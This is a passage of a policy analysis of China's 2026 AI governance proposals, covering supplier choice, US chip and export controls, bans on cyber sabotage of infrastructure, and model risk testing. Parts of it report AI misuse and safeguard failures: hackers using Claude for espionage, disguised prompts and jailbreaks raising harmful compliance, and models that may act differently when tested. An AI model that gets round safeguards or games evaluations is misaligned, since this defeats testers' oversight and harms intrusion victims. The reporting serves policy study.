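Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. This resembles China's standard but is narrower, because it would let a government discriminate against countries that are not partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, treats the June order as a sign of the further "securitisation of frontier AI". "Securitisation" is almost the same word that China used.

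Most of the European proposals were about building capacity. Renew Europe's *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), from the liberal group in the European Parliament, condemned the suspension and called for faster investment in research, infrastructure and computing. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by a body that advises the French government, cites two earlier cut-offs. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on the judge. The council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary office software and cloud hosting is unlikely. It wants Europe to develop its own AI models, and considers heavy reliance on American or Chinese ones a serious vulnerability. On that view, the right to choose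 between the two, as China proposes, would not solve Europe's problem.

### American chips and the American package

The United States has restricted chips for longer than it has restricted models. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes several rounds of controls since 2022, aimed particularly at China. In November 2023 the Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement that applies to Chinese companies even when they operate abroad. In May 2026 it confirmed that their foreign subsidiaries still need licences for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that this guidance was prompted by the question of whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries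 in countries like Malaysia.

US policy has also loosened at times. Since January 2026, the US Commerce Department has reviewed some applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and checks on customers and remote users.

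Controls on chip sales do not by themselves stop a Chinese company from using American chips remotely in another country's data centre. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which, as Rozenshtein explains, would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. If a large Chinese customer needed an American licence to use a Malaysian operator's American chips, and Washington refused it, the operator would have to turn the customer away. Such a restriction would come closer than the June order did to making others take sides, because it would limit whom a foreign company may serve, though it would impose no requirement on Malaysia's government.

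The US government also promotes American AI abroad. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes a programme announced in July 2025 under which groups of American-led companies offer complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Selected groups become eligible for financing support, preferential export licensing and diplomatic help. In principle, at least 51 percent of the hardware's value must be American, and the models must come from companies that Americans own and control. The groups may not include Chinese companies or use Chinese open-weight models. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" may supply the model, but only in its home country, as France's Mistral could in France. The Commerce Department received 78 applications.

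The packages exclude Chinese suppliers, but the terms GPPi describes bind the sellers, so a government could buy a package and still run a Chinese model elsewhere. GPPi warns, however, that Washington could make access to restricted chips conditional on buying American technology throughout. That would plainly conflict with China's principle, but GPPi presents it as a possibility, not current policy.

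*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) calls for the US government to use the programme as economic statecraft, instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. The June shutdown made such statecraft harder. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the government's readiness to abruptly cut off foreign access to its best models showed that the programme's strategy no longer mattered to decision makers. A White House spokesperson defended the move as part of balancing innovation and national security.

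### A health ministry's three options

A health ministry might want AI to summarise patient records and draft referral letters but own no AI chips. It could use an American model over the internet, run a Chinese open-weight model on rented hardware, or have a model trained in its own country. The table shows who could take away each layer the service depends on.

| Layer | American model over the internet | Chinese open-weight model on rented hardware | Locally trained model |
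|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The provider, or Washington | The hosting company; Washington can restrict new American chips | The hosting company, if the ministry rents; Washington can restrict new American chips |
| Data centre | The provider or its cloud partner | The hosting company, or the government where it operates | The hosting company, or the ministry's own government |
| Weights | The provider, or Washington | Nobody, once the ministry has a copy | Nobody abroad, if the ministry holds them |
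| Updates | The provider, or Washington | The developer, or Beijing | The local team |
| Staff | Mostly the provider's employees | Local engineers, who may leave | Many specialists, whom foreign companies may hire away |

The American model is the easiest to run, but it is also the easiest to lose because one order to one company can take away almost every layer at once. Local hosting would not solve this. The French AI and Digital Council says that keeping data and computing in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a cut-off of American services. Still, in June a ministry using one of Anthropic's older models would have kept its service, and one using Fable could have switched to another company's model after repeating its tests on medical work. The right China proposes would protect the ministry from pressure not to sign the American contract, but it would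 not clearly oblige Washington to let the service continue.

With the Chinese open-weight model, the ministry can keep the weights whatever happens. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Having the weights protects the ministry better than the position paper's right to choose does, because it does not depend on any government's good behaviour.

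Hardware is still a problem. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so the ministry would need at least seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold the weights, and more to process records. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card, but it will usually be less capable. The hosting company can also end the lease, and a Chinese host needs an American licence for advanced American chips wherever it operates.

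Access to updates is less certain than access to the weights. The developer may stop publishing new versions, and American chip policy can slow its work. The right China proposes would help if Washington refused chips to any data centre that ran Chinese models, since that would penalise the ministry's choice, but not if chips were merely scarce or expensive.

Training a model at home best fits the right to choose a path, but it also requires the most resources that the country lacks. Training from scratch takes far more computing than running a finished model, so it leaves a country more exposed to chip controls. Local teams therefore often start from another developer's weights. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a 2025 version of its Sea-Lion model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. Staffing is a constraint even in rich countries. The French council warns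 that France has few jobs for people who want to develop the most advanced models and struggles to keep its talent. China requests help with capacity building, but the request commits nobody to providing chips or training places.

The ministry could also reduce its risk without any new international rule by using the American model every day and keeping a tested open-weight model ready on separate hardware. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that joining the American export programme still had an upside. According to Axios, however, participating companies will need plans for the sudden loss of a layer.

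### Algeria's warning

Algeria warned in July 2026 that the digital divide might become a "security divide". At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that month, it also argued that emerging economies should help shape AI rather than remain passive consumers (Saada, 2026, *Algeria Calls for Inclusive AI Governance*).

The health ministry example shows how such a divide could arise. Models like Mythos are good at finding flaws in software. If only some countries' hospitals can use them to check their systems, attackers will find hospitals elsewhere easier to break into. The Commerce Department created a small version of this gap in late June, when it restored access for a list of trusted partners before everyone else.

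A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, which was the American reason for caution. If every country had a right to buy any model, the United States could not refuse a sale for that reason. Countries with such models could instead help others find and fix flaws in hospital software without handing over the models. This would address much of Algeria's worry and turn China's general request for capacity building into a specific service that governments could request.

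### Where Chinese models are popular

Chinese AI appears to do especially well where American AI is unavailable or expensive. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) that the Chinese company DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in any of these countries, so these shares partly reflect a lack of alternatives. Microsoft also estimated that DeepSeek's use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions, and pointed to its free chatbot and its partnerships with companies such as Huawei as reasons. Microsoft sells competing products, so it had little reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's success.

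Developers download Chinese models widely too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that in the year to August 2025, Chinese models made up about 17 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, and American ones just under 16 percent. Downloads do not show how many people use a model, or whether a government chose it.

GPPi names Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya as large markets where Chinese technology companies already have a sizeable presence and where it expects the United States to focus much of its effort. Price is the usual explanation for the appeal of Chinese models. Tao and Sun quote a New York Times comparison between American companies' often expensive products and similar Chinese technology offered for free. The Singaporean team also chose Qwen because it handled many Southeast Asian languages well. None of this evidence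 shows that countries adopt Chinese models because they share China's view of sovereignty.

### China's own restrictions

China also restricts its own exports. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in electronics and powerful magnets, and for magnets made from them. Several carmakers paused production in the following months because they lacked magnets. In October 2025 China announced that it would also require licences for some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. It would review exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses case by case. A month later it suspended the October rules for one year as part of a trade truce with the United States.

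China restricts exports of technology as well as materials. It bans the export of some rare-earth processing technology, and in 2020 it added content-recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok.

China defends these licences as lawful security measures that target no particular country and allow civilian trade. The United States defends its own controls in much the same way, so the term "over-securitization" is meaningful only if both countries' controls are held to the same test. The WTO ruled against earlier Chinese quotas and duties on rare earths in 2014, and China abolished them the next year. GPPi describes both countries' approaches to export control and promotion as increasingly aggressive.

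Not every Chinese model offers the independence of open weights. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, but it did not publish those of Qwen3-Max when it launched the model in September 2025. A ministry that used Qwen3-Max over the internet would depend on Alibaba and the Chinese government much as a ministry using an Anthropic model would depend on Anthropic and the US government. In its position paper, China does not ask developers to publish weights or to give notice before they withdraw a model.

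At home, China limits the choice of foreign AI. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules also allow the internet regulator to have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese law. The leading American chatbots are not officially available in mainland China, partly because the companies do not offer them there. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had also told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

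A defender of China can reply that the right to choose belongs to countries, not users. On this view, China exercises its digital sovereignty when it blocks a foreign chatbot, and other countries can do the same. The paper's wording allows this reading because it gives the right to "countries".

The reply also protects governments that exclude Chinese AI. GPPi reports that Washington has debated restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. If China called such a restriction discriminatory, American companies could make the same complaint about China's market.

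A right that belongs only to states also does little for many of the people who lose access. Those who lost it on 12 June were companies and individual subscribers, in a market where Anthropic said it served hundreds of millions of people. A bank in Lyon could invoke China's principle only if France took up its case. A doctor in Shanghai who preferred an American model could not invoke it, because her own government had made the choice. The position paper says that "all countries and peoples" should enjoy the benefits of development, which gives users some basis for arguing that their preferences matter, but it leaves the choice of technology to countries.

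## The call to keep cyberattacks off critical infrastructure

The firmest demand in China's paper is that "no country shall sabotage the critical infrastructure of others through cyber means." UN members already have a norm on this, which China helped write in 2015. China's new version is stricter in one way, since it makes no exception for attacks that international law permits, but it is narrower in other ways. It would forbid a government to black out a foreign city, but would not clearly forbid it to break into the city's power company and keep that access in case of war, which the United States accuses China of doing.

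### How the rule differs from the 2015 norm

Experts from 20 governments, including those of China, Russia and the United States, drafted the 11 UN norms, and the General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by them. Under the norm on attacks, a state should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. China's paper has no equivalent of either of two related norms, under which each state should protect its own critical infrastructure and respond when a state under attack asks for help.

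The reference to international law narrows the 2015 norm. In war, for example, a state may lawfully disable a power plant that supplies the enemy's army if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, but China's rule has no exception for such attacks.

The 2015 norm also covers supporting attacks by others, which China's rule does not mention. The EU (2026) warned the July session that states increasingly use companies, activists and criminals as deniable proxies, and accused Russia of doing so. A government that encouraged a criminal gang to lock up a foreign hospital's computers would breach the 2015 norm, but under China's wording it might claim that no country had sabotaged anything.

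China's delegation presented the rule differently in New York on 21 July, listing it among the subjects on which it wants new norms. The wording comes from the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a set of unofficial, machine-made transcripts that partly record interpreters. According to the transcript, China added that states should not steal key data from other countries' critical infrastructure, and left the defence industry off its list. China had already asked for a ban on such theft in its 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security. The transcript also records another wording from the American delegate that morning.

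| Version | What a state must not do | Supporting others' attacks | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN norm, 2015 | Intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its service to the public | Covered, if the state does so knowingly | Covers only acts that breach international law |
| China's paper | Sabotage it by cyber means | Not mentioned | None |
| China's statement, 21 July | Damage it or steal its key data | Not mentioned | None |
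| US statement, 21 July | Target it with malicious cyber activity | Covered, if the state does so knowingly | Depends on what "malicious" means |

None of these is legally binding. The norm carries the most weight because the General Assembly endorsed it by consensus, although Cuba objected in July that many states had no part in drafting it.

### Why the defence industry is on the list

China's paper lists "defense science, technology and industry" alongside water, energy and finance. The simplest explanation is that Chinese diplomats copied a domestic list. China's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure name eight sectors: public communications and information services, energy, transport, water, finance, public services, online government and the defence industry. The paper lists the last seven in the same order.

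China has not explained why it dropped communications, the first sector on its domestic list. The paper's list gives only examples, so telephone networks may still count. It does not name hospitals either, but "public services" could include them.

Treating arms makers as critical infrastructure is not unusual. The United States includes its defence industrial base among 16 critical sectors, and UN guidance from 2021 lets each state decide what it considers critical. But China's rule would treat a missile factory and a hospital alike, even though the factory is a lawful target in war and the hospital has special protection. An army could still lawfully bomb the factory, but the rule would forbid it from using malware to stop the machines, even if that killed fewer people.

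This makes the rule harder for other states to accept. Pakistan made a simpler request in July, that critical infrastructure, especially healthcare, energy and water, be off limits to cyberattacks in peace and war.

### Sabotage, spying and access kept for later

Hackers who enter a water company's network may copy its files, which is spying, or stop its pumps, which is sabotage. They may also do neither and stay hidden so that they can stop the pumps in a future crisis, which security officials call pre-positioning. Singapore described pre-positioning in July as an aim of sophisticated hacking groups, according to the United Nations transcript, and Switzerland said that state-backed groups were seeking lasting access to critical infrastructure.

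A company that runs critical infrastructure may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack, since both begin with the same break-in. A government that discovers intruders during a crisis may assume they are preparing an attack.

"Sabotage" in its ordinary sense covers shutting down a utility's pumps but not copying its files. It probably does not cover pre-positioning (gaining access to a network in order to disrupt it later) either, because nothing has yet stopped working. The 2015 norm has much the same gap. China's older doctrine of cyber sovereignty covers all three acts, because it forbids states to enter each other's networks without permission. China's diplomats could have used that broader rule in the paper but did not. A ban on sabotage alone is easier for major powers to keep, because they all spy, and international law has no general ban on peacetime espionage.

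It is also unclear whether a failed attack counts. Britain told the July session that Russian intelligence services had recently tried to attack Poland's energy infrastructure, and that a successful attack could have left up to 500,000 people without electricity in winter. A government could argue that the attack damaged nothing because it failed.

### Who broke the taboo

At a conference in Geneva on 4 May, the foreign ministry's cyber coordinator, Wang Lei, came closer than the paper to naming who had broken the taboo on cyber warfare. Wang (2026) said in *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei* that "a certain country" had openly claimed this year to have used cyber capabilities to damage others' critical infrastructure during regional conflicts. Wang added that, according to media reports, the operations had used advanced AI models.

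The description fits the United States best. After American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, President Trump said the lights of Caracas had largely gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US Cyber Command had supported the raid. Neither explained at the time how the power had gone out. Wang's use of the plural "regional conflicts" suggests China was also thinking of the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February.

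On 21 July, Iran claimed that the United States and Israel had launched more than 100 cyberattacks a day on its critical and civilian infrastructure during that war, some coordinated with physical strikes. It said the targets included banks, telecommunications, fuel distribution, energy facilities, data centres, schools and universities. It also accused the attackers of misusing the Starlink satellite service and exploiting products from the American companies Cisco and HP.

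Iran offered no technical evidence in its speech and did not say what it counted as an attack, so its figure of a hundred a day could refer to disabled systems or to blocked attempts. Those counts can differ greatly. At the same meeting, Albania said it had recorded more than 17 million attempted attacks in 2026, of which it classified nine as confirmed security incidents.

The American delegate did not deny Iran's account, and said he was glad Iran had noticed that the cyber domain was changing. Israel replied that its operations had complied with international law, including the laws of war, and accused Iran of cyberattacks on hospitals.

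Governments had used cyberattacks against infrastructure before 2026. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010 and widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. In December 2015, hackers whom the United States and Britain later linked to Russian military intelligence cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers. The suspected governments denied involvement or stayed silent. If there was a taboo, it was mainly against admitting such attacks, and a president would break it by boasting about a blackout.

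### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

American officials accuse a hacking group they call Volt Typhoon of pre-positioning for China. Microsoft first described the group publicly in May 2023. In February 2024 three US agencies, supported by agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, reported that it had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years.

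The agencies concluded that China wanted to be able to disrupt American infrastructure in a major crisis or war. They inferred this mainly from the intruders' choice of targets and behaviour, which did not fit ordinary espionage. They published technical descriptions that network operators could check against their own records, and the Justice Department released court documents about an FBI operation to remove the group's software from hundreds of American routers. Dragos, a security company, later reported that the intruders had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts.

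China denies this. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued in three reports in 2024 that American agencies had invented the story to win funding from Congress. The center attributed the activity to a criminal ransomware group and cited leaked documents about a CIA tool that could plant misleading clues in foreign languages. Those documents don't show that anyone planted such clues in this case. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Most of the Americans present took this as an indirect admission, though China has never admitted responsibility in public.

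Salt Typhoon, a separate campaign, was mainly espionage. American officials said in late 2024 that the hackers had broken into at least nine US telecommunications companies, obtained records of many people's calls, and listened to the calls of a small number of political and government figures. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries published a joint technical report linking the activity to three named Chinese companies, which they said supplied China's military and intelligence services. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations and said that China opposes hacking in all forms.

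China's paper would not forbid the Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon campaigns as the United States describes them. Volt Typhoon is not publicly known to have shut anything down, and Salt Typhoon copied data from a sector the paper does not name. The version China read out on 21 July is harder to reconcile with Salt Typhoon because it forbids the theft of key data.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

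In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had stopped a spying campaign in which hackers used its Claude model to do 80 to 90 percent of the work. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Humans stepped in mainly to approve important decisions. The model sometimes produced false results, such as passwords that did not work.

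Anthropic could see how the hackers used its product, which outsiders could not. But it did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that other companies would need to confirm the attribution, and some security researchers criticised it for this. China's foreign ministry denied involvement.

The paper's rule would not cover this campaign either, even though finance and online government are on its list, because the hackers were stealing information. The case does support China's general warning that AI makes attacks easier.

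### China's accusations against the NSA

China accuses the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, of similar conduct. In September 2022 the virus response centre and the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 reported that the NSA had broken into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and military research. They said that they had identified 41 hacking tools, many matching NSA tools that an unknown group leaked in 2016 and 2017, and that the attacks followed American working hours and holidays. Other hackers could have reused the leaked tools, so the match alone does not prove who was responsible.

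In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and sought them over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. They also accused the agency of attacking energy, transport, water, communications and defence research institutions in the surrounding province, nearly the same sectors that the 2026 paper lists. They released few technical details about those attacks.

China's Ministry of State Security made a more specific accusation that October. It said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time, and had tried to plant a capability that could later disable a precise timing system. China's national computer emergency team published a technical analysis. If the accusation is true, the NSA was pre-positioning. China evidently regards that as a serious offence when it is the target, but its position paper does not forbid the practice.

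The United States has neither confirmed nor disproved these accounts, but they are broadly plausible. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency had broken into servers of the Chinese company Huawei, and The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed disruptive software in Russia's power grid. Trump denied that report.

The published case against Volt Typhoon is stronger than China's case against the NSA, because several governments and private companies contributed evidence and a victim came forward. Still, most of the evidence on both sides comes from rivals. Russia insisted in July that anyone accusing a state should provide evidence, and Cuba complained that no multilateral body could impartially determine where an attack came from. China's paper does not propose such a body.

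### The dispute over the laws of war

China cites the UN Charter's ban on force, which governs whether one state may attack another. It does not cite international humanitarian law (the laws of war), which governs how both sides must fight once a war has begun, whoever started it. This law requires armies to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, take precautions, and refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain.

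China told the July session that states should apply this law to cyberspace with "greater prudence". It argued on 22 July, according to the United Nations transcript, that the legal and technical difficulties remain unresolved and that in cyber conflicts it is already hard to tell peace from war and civilians from combatants. It added that large technology companies from "certain countries" make this harder by taking part in conflicts. In the same speech, China asked major countries to use cyber technologies in armed conflicts "with caution". This wording is much weaker than "no country shall" and leaves it unclear whether the ban on sabotage is meant to apply in war.

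Cuba went further and rejected the automatic application of humanitarian law, which it saw as a step towards militarising cyberspace. It feared that states would equate cyberattacks with military attacks and claim a right to respond in self-defence. But that right comes from Article 51 of the UN Charter, so leaving out humanitarian law would not remove it.

Switzerland, speaking for 33 states including Brazil, Egypt, Ghana and Mexico, said that applying humanitarian law to cyberspace does not make war there more likely, and that failing to apply it leaves civilians less protected. The EU also denied that applying the law legitimises cyber warfare. Brazil argued that if recognising that the law applies endorsed cyber war, then the existence of humanitarian law would legitimise the use of force in general.

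On 21 July, the International Committee of the Red Cross said, without naming any state, that cyber operations in recent conflicts had caused power cuts and disrupted transport, banking, water supplies and food production, sometimes without causing physical damage. It said they had also hit medical facilities and humanitarian organisations, including the Red Cross itself.

The Red Cross shares China's concern about technology companies. It said that when a company serves both an army and the public, attacks on the company's systems can harm civilians who rely on the same services. It also warned that civilian hackers often ignore or do not know the limits that humanitarian law sets. China treats these problems as reasons to go slowly in applying the law, while the Red Cross wants states to agree on practical ways to protect civilians.

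China raises real difficulties about how to apply the laws of war to cyber operations, but these do not show that the laws don't apply. Israel, for example, accepts that they apply but doubts that every rule made for physical objects carries over to data. China is a party to the Geneva Conventions and their first additional protocol, which protects drinking water installations, among other things. It also joined the consensus on a 2021 UN expert report, which noted that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles does not encourage conflict.

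The paper also doesn't mention human rights law. Its rule protects only "the critical infrastructure of others", so a government can shut down its own country's networks without breaking it. Iran cut off most internet access during protests in January 2026, six months before it complained of attacks on its telecommunications. In July, the Kenya ICT Action Network, speaking for several civil society groups, said that states must never use cybersecurity to justify internet shutdowns or censorship. Access Now, a digital rights group, also asked the Global Mechanism to strengthen human rights protections, according to CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026). China signed the main treaty on freedom of expression, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in 1998 but has not ratified it.

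## A global standard for testing the risks of large AI models

China asks states to promote global standards and a system for "testing and assessing the risk levels of AI large models". Such a system could help many governments. A health ministry can check whether a model writes good referral letters, but probably not whether the same model would help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. The proposal implies that testers would sort models into levels, but it does not say what they would test for or what would happen if a model were rated high-risk.

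China had been more specific a year earlier. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in full by Xinhua, called for a system to test AI risks, with controls that vary by type and level of risk. Existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization would speed up work on safety standards, and leading AI countries would work with developing ones on platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. The 2026 paper mentions neither these bodies nor the platforms. On 24 November 2026, however, the state news site China.com.cn announced that China was leading a proposal for the first international standard on governing generative AI.

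### Cybersecurity or every kind of risk

In the official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote "risk levels" without specifying the risks. Tao and Sun, describing the same proposal in the Global Times, wrote "cybersecurity risk levels". They may have translated the Chinese text themselves, in which case the ministry's translators may have dropped a word. Xinhua also wrote in Chinese about the risks that AI poses to cybersecurity (网络安全), but it did not quote the sentence on testing, so its report does not show which meaning is right. The narrower meaning seems more likely because China says later in the same sentence that AI should be a "shield" for cybersecurity, but delegations that rely on the English text will find the broader one.

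A cybersecurity grade would cover whether a model can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and carry out an intrusion without human help. It might also cover how easily outsiders can hijack the model itself. A general grade would add dangers that a cybersecurity grade would miss, such as help with biological weapons. For example, CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a Washington think tank report that the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation, says that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 38.6 percent on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6 percent.

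The broader meaning would also include politics. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that Chinese authorities had started building a safety benchmark to address problems such as data leaks and false answers. A notice in the Securities Times about what appears to be the same project lists "value alignment" and content safety among its subjects. In China, content safety includes the "core socialist values" that providers must uphold.

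American testers examine political content too. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. A global standard that graded political answers would probably fail, because governments disagree about which answers are safe and which are propaganda. They agree much more about what counts as a successful computer break-in.

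### What a grading system needs

Testers would need a list of dangerous abilities, and tasks that reveal them. To test for hacking, they might build a copy of a company's network and see whether the model can reach a protected file. China's national standard for evaluating large models, in force since February 2025, would not help much because it measures how well a model understands and generates material.

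The system would also need rules on how hard testers must try to elicit harmful answers, because the same models could look safe in one laboratory and dangerous in another, depending on how testers phrase their requests. Shen (2026) reported in China Science Daily on a Chinese study that put 313 high-risk questions about science and technology to 38 Chinese and foreign models. Undisguised harmful requests succeeded 7.6 percent of the time, but the most effective disguise raised this to 53.8 percent.

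That study measured whether models refuse, not what they can do. To find out what a model can do, testers usually want good tools, enough time and attempts, and a version of the model without safeguards. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

The thresholds between levels depend partly on judgement. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. These operations are easy to count, but the total doesn't directly measure any dangerous ability. In *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (2026), Jia Kun and colleagues found that existing schemes for grading language models were fragmented and proposed high, medium and low levels. They adapted DREAD, a method from software security that scores a threat by factors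 such as the damage it could do and the number of people it could affect.

China's own guidance shows why one risk grade per model may not be enough. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has an appendix of principles for grading AI risks. The 2025 edition based the grade on how intelligent a system is, and where and how widely people use it. By those criteria, the same model could be low-risk in a school and high-risk in a power station.

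Finally, testers need access to the models, and each risk level needs a consequence, such as a public warning, a delayed release or a limit on who may use the model. China's paper provides for risk levels but not for any of the other requirements.

### What Kimi K3.1 Pro's score would tell a tester

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that month, in "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills", that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

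The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but this cancelled only about a sixth of the 57.5 points that Moonshot had gained over the previous model. One likely reason is that a model that programs well can work out much of hacking for itself. According to the United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*, Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, said at a UN side event in July that Anthropic had trained its Mythos model to write software, and that the model's skill in cybersecurity emerged from this.

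The score does not show which tasks the model failed. If it failed the hardest ones, such as getting through a well-defended network unaided, Moonshot may have removed the model's most dangerous abilities. If it failed only because it lacked some known techniques, an attacker could describe them in the prompt.

The score also does not show how much repeated attempts would help an attacker. If the model has an 81 percent chance of solving each task, and the attempts are independent, a second attempt raises the chance of success to about 96 percent. But if it always solves the same 81 percent of the tasks and always fails the rest, further attempts do not help. A tester who allowed only one attempt at each task could not tell these cases apart.

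The grade would also depend on the threshold the tester set for each level. Moonshot's changes would have kept the model out of the highest level if that level began at 85 percent, but would have made no difference if it began at 50 percent. Outsiders can now check the 81 percent figure, but they would need the unfiltered version to check the 90.5 percent figure.

Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026). A company that hosts its model can respond to a bad grade by blocking users, watching for attacks or withdrawing the model. Moonshot can no longer do any of this, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model on the material Moonshot removed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested a similar method for biological dangers. Models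 trained without the relevant texts resisted a good deal of later retraining, but could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

Testers should therefore grade an open-weight model before its developer publishes the weights, and the grade should cover what the model could do after an attacker modified it. OpenAI tested for this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, by training a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Kimi's weights were published twelve days after the model was released, and a bad grade during that time could still have kept them private. Testers who grade a model after its weights are public can only warn network defenders about what attackers now have.

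Restricting every model with a high grade would also hurt defenders. Reavis said that when autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the library of open models, safeguards on the leading closed models stopped its staff from using them to analyse the attack. The staff used an open-weight model instead, apparently a Chinese one.

### Tests that governments already run

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests models before release by agreement with developers. It sorts hacking tasks by the experience a human would need, from apprentice to expert, similar to the levels China has in mind. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested. It can advise a company but cannot stop a release.

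CAISI tested DeepSeek's models by downloading the weights, without DeepSeek's help. Using a common method of bypassing safeguards, its testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. Buyers would get information quickly, but it would come from the US government, and American companies compete with China's. Other countries would have more reason to trust the results if they could repeat the tests.

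President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to American models up to 30 days before release, Conner noted in Lawfare. Thirty days is enough for serious testing and for warning the owners of vulnerable software. But the administration was still withholding the framework's details in November, according to The Information's "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework", so other countries cannot adopt its methods.

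China relies more on companies. Providers of public AI services test their own models and register them with the regulator, which can refuse registration. A 2024 technical document, which preceded the current national standard, required providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and required acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the current standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, with a note expressing doubt that China can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition among its AI companies.

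| Scheme | What testers examine | Access before release | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | By agreement | The developer decides |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek | Ability, security and political content | None; testers download the weights | A public report |
| US framework of June 2026 | Not public | Up to 30 days, voluntary | Not public |
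| China's registration system | Mostly the content of answers | The provider tests its own model | The regulator can refuse registration |

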